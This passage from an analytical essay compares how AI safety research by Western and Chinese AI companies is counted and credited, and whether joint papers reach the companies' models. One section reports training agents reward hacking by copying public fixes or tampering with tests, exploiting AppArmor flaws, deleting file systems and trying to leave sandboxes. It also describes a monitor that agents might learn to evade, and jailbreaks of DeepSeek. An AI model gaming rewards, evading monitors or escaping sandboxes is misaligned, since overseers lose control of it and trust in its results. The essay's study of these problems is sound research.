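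The study also missed some of the companies' own research. In the comments on Stein-Perlman's *IAPS* (2024), a post about the study, Arthur Conmy of Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote that the data lacked about half of the company's interpretability work. Oscar Delaney replied that most of the missing papers weren't on the company's website and didn't match the search keywords. He chose not to add them because adding papers for only one company would make the data inconsistent.

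Conmy also pointed out that the study included some of Anthropic's informal research updates but not comparable blog posts from Google DeepMind. Delaney explained that Anthropic had described the updates as papers on its website. So a company's total depended partly on how it labelled its work, which would also be a problem for any comparison with Chinese companies.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who wrote the post, used some of the study's data for his *List of AI safety papers from companies, 2023–2024*. He mostly left out collaborations with outside researchers, an omission he called "pretty bad". Crediting Tencent with every university paper its engineers joined, while taking the Western figures from this list, would make Tencent look much better than it should.

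Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, used fractional counting instead. They compared five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities from January 2020 to March 2025.

Before the adjustment for authorship, the companies had 383 safety and reliability papers and the universities had 795. Strauss and colleagues do not give adjusted safety totals in the same form, but their other figures allow an estimate. After the adjustment, the companies had 1,527 generative AI papers, of which 16%, or about 244, concerned safety and reliability. The universities had 3,578, of which 12%, or about 429, did. Switching from fractional to any-affiliation counting therefore multiplies the companies' safety total by about 1.6 and the universities' by about 1.9.

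The figure of 1.6 suggests that company staff made up nearly two-thirds of the authors on the average safety paper with a company's name on it. That is a larger share than StepFun had on *Reward Shaping* or Tencent had on *Super(ficial)-alignment*, but it is weak evidence that Chinese companies contribute less, because those are both joint papers and the Western average includes papers that companies wrote alone.

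Strauss and colleagues assigned each author with two affiliations to a single institution, choosing one of the 11 they were studying where possible. A student who listed both Fudan and Microsoft would count entirely as a Microsoft author. If someone added Alibaba to the study but no Chinese universities, every student with an Alibaba internship would raise Alibaba's total by a full author's share. Adding Tsinghua as well would create ties that the researchers would need a rule to break.

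Strauss and colleagues found "surprisingly little co-authorship" between the companies and six universities they studied, although Google DeepMind's staff often join papers that others lead. One explanation is that many of DeepMind's partners work elsewhere, at places such as Mila or in programmes such as MATS.

They also saw signs that companies published less generative AI research in 2024 than in 2023, with the steepest fall at Google DeepMind, which may be holding back results for competitive reasons. If this continues, the gap with Chinese companies could narrow even if the counting rule stays the same and the Chinese companies publish no more than before.

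Neither study covers a Chinese company, so neither can supply the k that the comparison needs.

### What the Chinese figures can and cannot settle

The earlier sample includes eight joint papers with a Chinese frontier company, of which only *Oyster-I* was clearly company-led. Dividing eight by one would give a k of 8, but this is far too high because the search for joint papers left out those that companies wrote alone, such as the Qwen team's paper on reward hacking. Adding four such papers would reduce k to 2.4, slightly below Google DeepMind's.

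Yamauchi and Katsurai's conference data allows a rough estimate of k for companies in general. Companies wrote 277 papers alone and 1,919 with academics. If they provided the first author on a fifth of the joint papers, they led about 661 of all 2,196 papers, which gives a k of 3.3.

This is higher than Google DeepMind's 2.5, and Alibaba and Microsoft Research Asia produced many of the papers. But the estimate covers all AI research and treats the first author's institution as the leader. It also combines Chinese and Western companies, so either group's figure could be higher than the other's.

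The number of joint papers alone is a poor substitute for k. Alibaba had 544 at these conferences, compared with 80 for Huawei, 57 for Google and 44 for Baidu. A company can have many joint papers because it depends on universities or because it publishes a lot overall. Google may also prefer other conferences. To calculate k, someone would also have to count the papers each company led.

For safety research, the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project at Georgetown University, publishes any-affiliation counts for both groups of companies. ETO's *AI safety* counts articles from 2019 to 2024 with at least one author from the company:

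| Company | Safety articles | Average citations per article |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 326 | 99.7 |
| IBM | 241 | 45.0 |
| Amazon | 194 | 59.0 |
| Tencent | 162 | 73.6 |
| Alibaba | 125 | 77.9 |
| Meta | 124 | 70.5 |
| Baidu | 76 | 63.1 |

Google appears to lead with 363 articles. Microsoft has twice as many as Tencent, but Tencent and Alibaba match or exceed Meta. By this measure, there is no general gap between Western and Chinese companies, although the largest American producers are well ahead.

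However, the measure is a poor guide to frontier safety. OpenAI and Anthropic are not in the top ten on ETO's list of companies, so they have no more articles than Baidu, which is tenth. Few people would conclude that Baidu does as much work on catastrophic risks as Anthropic.

Part of the explanation is the definition of safety research. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* used a "very broad" one and a model trained to find matching articles, with some false positives. ETO's database may also lack research that companies publish on their own websites. Strauss and colleagues found no Anthropic papers in OpenAlex, a large research database, and had to collect them from the company's site. However, ETO also omits articles published only in Chinese, which could lower the totals for Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu.

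A rule that credited joint papers would probably narrow the ratio somewhat, because Chinese frontier companies seem to lead so few safety papers that even modest university collaborations would give them a high k. The difference in paper counts would probably grow, since Google DeepMind alone would gain 65. Both are guesses. A proper test would use the same conferences and definition of safety, add the nine Chinese companies to the list of organisations, and count each company's papers under both rules.

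### An index that grades both groups

Paper counts also don't measure quality. Ryan Greenblatt, another commenter on Stein-Perlman's post, wrote that counting papers "isn't going to be a good strategy" for comparing safety research inside and outside the companies. The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, instead asks experts to judge the research.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies, including Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai, on 37 indicators in six areas. One indicator, "Technical AI Safety Research", covers publications relevant to extreme risks, such as work on interpretability and tests for dangerous capabilities. It is in the "Existential Safety" area, along with indicators for a company's strategy, internal monitoring and support for outside research.

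A panel of seven experts reads the evidence and grades each company in six areas, though not every expert grades every area. The experts decide how much weight to give each indicator, and no formula converts a number of papers into a grade. The institute averages the experts' grades for each area, then averages the six areas to get an overall score.

In the summer 2026 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a D+ for existential safety and Google DeepMind a D. All three Chinese companies received an F, but so did three Western companies, Meta, xAI and Mistral.

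The institute does not explain in the index's published method who gets credit for a joint paper. For technical research, it starts with the records of AILabWatch, a project run by Stein-Perlman, and adds newer work and research from companies that AILabWatch does not cover. If the Western records omit most collaborations, as Stein-Perlman's list does, but the institute's own searches for Chinese companies include them, the experts would see a fuller record for the Chinese companies.

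Joint papers could also count toward the grade through the indicator for outside research, which covers funding, mentoring, access to models and collaboration with external researchers. A company that lent two engineers to a Tsinghua project could get credit there without anyone having to claim that the company led the work. This seems sensible, because it separates helping with research from directing it.

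Counting joint papers more fairly could not change the overall scores much. Suppose the experts weighted all four existential safety indicators equally and raised Z.ai's mark for technical research from F (0) to A (4). Its existential safety score would rise by one point and its overall score by a sixth of a point, from 0.88 to 1.05. That would still be about half of Google DeepMind's 2.01.

Tencent, which co-wrote all three of the clearly frontier-safety papers in the earlier sample, would gain nothing, because the index does not cover it.

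## Whether the research reaches the companies' models

Whether a joint paper is part of a company's safety work depends on what the company did afterwards, not on how much credit it should get under counting rules. The main evidence is in the technical reports and model cards (short descriptions of a model's abilities and limits) that companies publish with new models.

### Four signs of a link

Four signs would suggest that a joint paper belongs to a company's own safety work:

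1. The paper studies the company's current model, so the findings could still change how the company trains or guards it.
2. A later technical report from the company cites the paper or uses its method.
3. The company deploys the safeguard, either in its products or in the systems where it trains its models.
4. The company's staff continue the work, in further papers or in a team with that job.

The first sign is weak when anyone can download the model. For example, Huawei and Zhejiang University retrained DeepSeek's R1 model to avoid toxic and politically sensitive answers. DeepSeek does not appear to have taken part, according to Jackson (2025) in *Huawei Unveils ‘Safe’ DeepSeek Model to Meet China’s AI Content Rules*, so anyone going by the model's name would credit the wrong company. The sign is much stronger if the model is unreleased.

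Citations can also mislead, since engineers may cite a colleague's paper out of courtesy or use an idea without citing anyone. A company provides better evidence when it describes using the method on its own model and reports how well it worked.

The most convincing sign that research has reached a company's models would be a deployed safeguard based on it, but companies seldom describe their safeguards in enough detail for anyone to trace them to a paper. A deployed safeguard may also work badly. DeepSeek reported in its technical papers that its model's jailbreak rate was up to three times that of comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?*. DeepSeek claimed that a "risk control system" had solved the problem, but testers at the China Media Project still easily obtained instructions for making weapons and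 drugs, including on DeepSeek's own website.

The fourth sign takes the longest to appear. It is stronger if the company pays for a team, because a single researcher may stay with a topic out of personal interest.

### Applying the signs to joint papers

The table applies the four signs to three university-led papers from the earlier sample and to a newer paper that DeepSeek led.

| Paper | Company's current model? | Used in a company report? | Safeguard deployed? | Work continued? |
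|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Super(ficial)-alignment* (Tencent) | No | None known | None known | No shared Tencent authors with *The Missing Half* |
| *The Missing Half* (Tencent) | No | None known | None known | Too recent to tell |
| *Reward Shaping* (StepFun) | No | None known | None known | None known |
| *DeepSeek Elastic Compute* (DeepSeek) | Yes, in training | Yes | Yes, in training | Yes |

None of the three university-led papers has a known link to a model from the company that co-wrote it. This is weak evidence that no link exists, because a full search of Tencent's Hunyuan reports and StepFun's Step reports could still find one.

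A link to *Reward Shaping* would be fairly easy to recognise, because StepFun would have to describe training a model with the paper's Preference as Reward formula. For *Super(ficial)-alignment*, the link might be a Hunyuan report describing a test of whether a strong model makes mistakes where its weaker supervisor cannot catch them. *The Missing Half* came out only in February 2026, so Tencent has had little time to use it.

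Nothing connects the reduced cyber capabilities of Tencent's Hy4 model to a joint paper either.

Alibaba shows slightly more continuity, as the name Yingshui Tan appears on both *Oyster-I* and the Peking University survey *AI Deception*. But Alibaba led *Oyster-I*, which came out two months before the survey. If this is the same person, their work began in a company project and later contributed to a university's, which is the opposite of university research reaching the company.

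*DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang et al., 2026) describes a platform for running sandboxes, closed-off environments where an AI agent can use programs and files during training. The paper has more than 80 authors, nearly all from DeepSeek, but the first, Jialiang Huang, also lists Tsinghua as an affiliation. Tsinghua would therefore get half a paper under first-author counting but only around a hundredth under fractional counting.

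DeepSeek used the platform to train its V4.1-Flash model, according to the company's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). DeepSeek built the platform during the move from its V3 to its V4 models, when it needed many more environments for training agents. For V4.1, it expanded the platform to run millions of sandboxes at once and to contain agents that misbehave.

The contents of this joint paper clearly reached a model, but that gives little support to the idea that research reaches companies' models through universities. The company needed the system, built it and supplied almost all the authors. Most of the engineering is about scale and cost, so the paper is at best partly about safety.

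### Reward hacking in the companies' own reports

The first two signs are present in company-led work on reward hacking. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen team describes training coding agents on real software problems from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The agents earn a reward by passing a set of tests, as in *The Missing Half*. Since the original fix is often public, an agent can pass by finding and copying it.

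The team had already removed later changes from each project's history and cut off internet access for tasks that did not need it. Agents still retrieved existing solutions in 4.32% of attempts. Of those attempts, 72% passed the tests, compared with 60% of all attempts, so training was still rewarding agents for looking up the answer. Attempts that tampered with the tests passed only 47% of the time.

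The Qwen team responded with a monitor that works in four steps:

1. It records the agent's commands, network use, opened files and edits.
2. It compares the record with a list of suspicious patterns, such as opening the original repair.
3. If it finds a match, it applies a penalty that reduces the agent's reward.
4. At intervals, an AI reviewer examines a sample of recent attempts for new tricks, and the team adds recurring ones to the list.

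On three sets of coding problems, the average results were:

| Share of attempts | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Triggered the monitor | 37.76% | 1.31% |
| Passed the tests and triggered the monitor | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed the tests without triggering it | 40.22% | 60.53% |

The overall pass rate, which is the sum of the last two rows, fell from about 69% to 61%. The model looked worse on this ordinary measure, although it solved more problems without any cheating that the monitor could detect.

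The same monitor supplied both the penalty and the measurement, so some of the improvement could come from agents that learned to cheat in ways the monitor misses. The regular updates make this less likely, but a check by people, or by a second monitor not used in the training, would be better evidence.

The Qwen team also built a judge for web pages that clicks through a page as a user would. Models trained with judges that looked only at code and screenshots had learned to write ever longer code, which raised their scores. The team used the new judge in the full training process for Qwen-Max, one of its main models.

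The paper's title page lists only the Qwen Team. Part of the project used 125,528 records of senior engineers at the company working with a coding assistant. A university could not easily have obtained this data, which is one reason for a company to do such research itself.

The Qwen team credits the idea of monitoring an agent's whole course of action to a 2025 paper by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI. The team's account of its monitor does not cite *The Missing Half*, although that paper had tested Qwen models in similar training four months earlier. Alibaba's engineers evidently learn from papers they did not co-write. University findings could reach a company the same way, and author lists would not show it.

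DeepSeek gives fewer numbers but describes more dramatic behaviour. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, the company's agents often attempted reward hacking during training. Some exploited recently disclosed flaws in AppArmor, a Linux tool that limits what a program can do, and others found answers through the services that supply software packages. Agents also deleted essential files and, in some cases, the whole file system.

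DeepSeek now restricts each sandbox separately and controls its network access. If an agent crashes its environment, the attempt counts as a failure, and the training system receives a signal about the damage. Before training begins, another agent checks coding tasks for ways to cheat. The model's own developers made these deployed safeguards. However, the report's table of contents lists no section on safety, and its account of misbehaving agents omits how many agents misbehaved and how often the restrictions failed.

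Other Chinese developers have described similar problems. Colville found that Z.ai and the electronics company Xiaomi had also reported agents using available network access to look for answers outside the test. Moonshot reported that its Kimi K3 model sometimes crashed the training systems. In late September 2026, Alibaba compared its Qwen3.8 with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Z.ai, and found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the most likely to try to leave the sandbox. Qwen3.8 also tried. Alibaba did not measure whether the attempts succeeded.

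None of the papers Colville surveyed describes an agent breaking out of a properly secured sandbox or harming an outside organisation's systems. But companies choose what to include in such papers, and Chinese rules require them to report serious incidents to the authorities, not to the public.

Reward hacking also costs developers money, because an agent that copies answers learns less about programming. The companies would have reason to study it even if they had no interest in loss of control. Their work is still useful for safety, but it is weaker evidence that safety motivates them than a published test of whether a model helps people make biological weapons would be.

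### What the SemiAnalysis review measured

Such detailed accounts are unusual. The SemiAnalysis review of 857 releases, which came out in October 2026, goes back to 2021 and ends on 15 September 2026. The Indian Express carried Reuters' account of the results:

| Finding | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety result for the named model | 31 | 3.6% |
| Result available at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
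| No safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |

The nine are among the 31, so users could not have read the results for the other 22 before those models came out. Another 13 releases presumably had some safety disclosure, but no result specific enough to count.

SemiAnalysis covered 741 product models and 116 research models, according to Arab 48. Its researchers recorded each model's release date, its licence and whether its weights were public, then searched model cards, launch notes and technical reports for safety results. They counted numbers or substantial findings on topics such as refusals or dangerous capabilities, but not statements that the company had trained the model safely or had run evaluations.

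The researchers also did not apply a result for one model to its other sizes and versions, which can greatly affect a company's percentage. A company that releases a model in eight sizes and publishes a test of only the largest gets credit for one release in eight, while a company that releases one model and publishes the same test scores 100 percent. SemiAnalysis therefore warned against using the percentages to rank companies by safety.

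The review could overlook some of the research described above. The reported categories do not include reward hacking, so the Qwen team's figures might not count, even though the behaviour is relevant to loss of control. DeepSeek's account of its agents gives no figures to count. Because the researchers searched the companies' own release documents, they could miss a relevant result in a joint paper if the company never mentioned it.

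The review therefore measures disclosure, as Baptista also makes clear in *Selon un rapport, les développeurs chinois d'IA ne publient les résultats*. A company might keep its results private or give them only to a regulator. Transformer raised the same possibility in *The problem with DeepSeek* in December 2025, after finding no mention of pre-release safety tests in the documentation for DeepSeek's V3.2 model.

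Some tests of the companies' models are unpublished or anonymised. In July 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, the government think tank behind the Fangsheng platform, released evaluations of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai), and rated nine of them as medium risk. But ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* notes that most of the academy's reported results are anonymised, so readers can learn that it tested Qwen models but not how a particular one did.

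Outside tests can also reveal safeguards whose origin nobody has published. CAISI, the American government's centre for evaluating AI models, found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 seemed to resist jailbreaks and hijacking by attackers better than other Chinese models that anyone can download. Its safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of American models. Someone probably worked on making the model resist attacks, but the test cannot show whether the methods came from Z.ai's engineers, Tsinghua or papers by unrelated researchers.

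The 3.6% figure shows that the companies rarely published safety test results for outsiders to check, even for models they released to the world. Companies that seldom publish these results probably publish even less about which research led to a safeguard, so a missing link between a joint paper and a model is not surprising. The review gave no comparable figure for American companies, so it cannot show how far behind them the Chinese companies are.

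### ByteDance's new department

ByteDance's recent reorganisation suggests that companies want this work done within their model-building teams. In October 2026 its model-building team, Seed, announced a department called Seed Model-Alignment & Preparedness. The department will train models to follow human intentions and safety limits, and will prepare for misuse involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The department's head, Yan Lin, reports directly to Seed's leader, Wu Yonghui, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *字节跳动设立AI安全与对齐部门 防范AI代理风险*.

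Lianhe Zaobao reports that Chinese model teams had mostly left safety and alignment to their company's general compliance system. Seed is reportedly the first Chinese frontier laboratory to set up a separate department for them. If that is right, it may help explain why joint papers are so hard to connect to the companies' models. Compliance staff mainly check that products meet the rules, so they could work with a professor on deceptive AI without having any say in how the company trains its next model.

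The earlier sample fits this explanation but is far too small to establish it. The Tencent authors on two of the papers worked at WeChat, and *Oyster-I* apparently came from Alibaba's security department. The reward-hacking research that did reach models came from the developers of Qwen and DeepSeek.

The new department will include the Responsible AI team, which is the ByteDance group on Concordia AI's 2024 list, and part of the team that works on chat models. ByteDance is therefore moving existing safety researchers closer to the people who train its models. This is some evidence of the fourth sign for the Responsible AI team as a whole, but not for *SafeSci*, ByteDance's joint paper with Shanghai AI Laboratory, because nothing shows that the same researchers worked on it.

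Seed also plans to hire ten researchers, in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose. It has promised the department computing power comparable to that of its frontier-model teams, according to The News International's *China’s ByteDance makes major AI safety push with global hiring drive*. The planned hiring and computing power suggest that the company doesn't expect universities to do most of its safety research.

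Seed wants to work with universities and research institutes and to arrange independent tests, according to IT Masters Mag's *ByteDance crea equipo de seguridad de AI*. It also promises to apply the results of its safety research when it trains, evaluates and deploys models. But the magazine's wording suggests this means Seed's own studies, so the promise may not cover university-led research. UDN's *字節跳動成立AI安全部門 防AI代理失控* likewise lists the outside partners as research institutions and third-party evaluators, and describes the cooperation as public.

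The announcement suggests that ByteDance is moving the central work closer to its model team, while universities help with research and check the results. It does not suggest that ByteDance is taking work away from universities, because the earlier arrangement, according to the press, was a compliance system inside the company. The collaborations could become more useful, since the professors' partners at ByteDance would now work alongside the people who train the model.

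So far this is only a plan. If university research does reach Seed's models, the company's future model reports should name research from its university partners and describe what Seed changed because of it. If the reports cite only Seed's own work, or mention universities only as testers, it will look more likely that the safety methods in its models come from in-house research.
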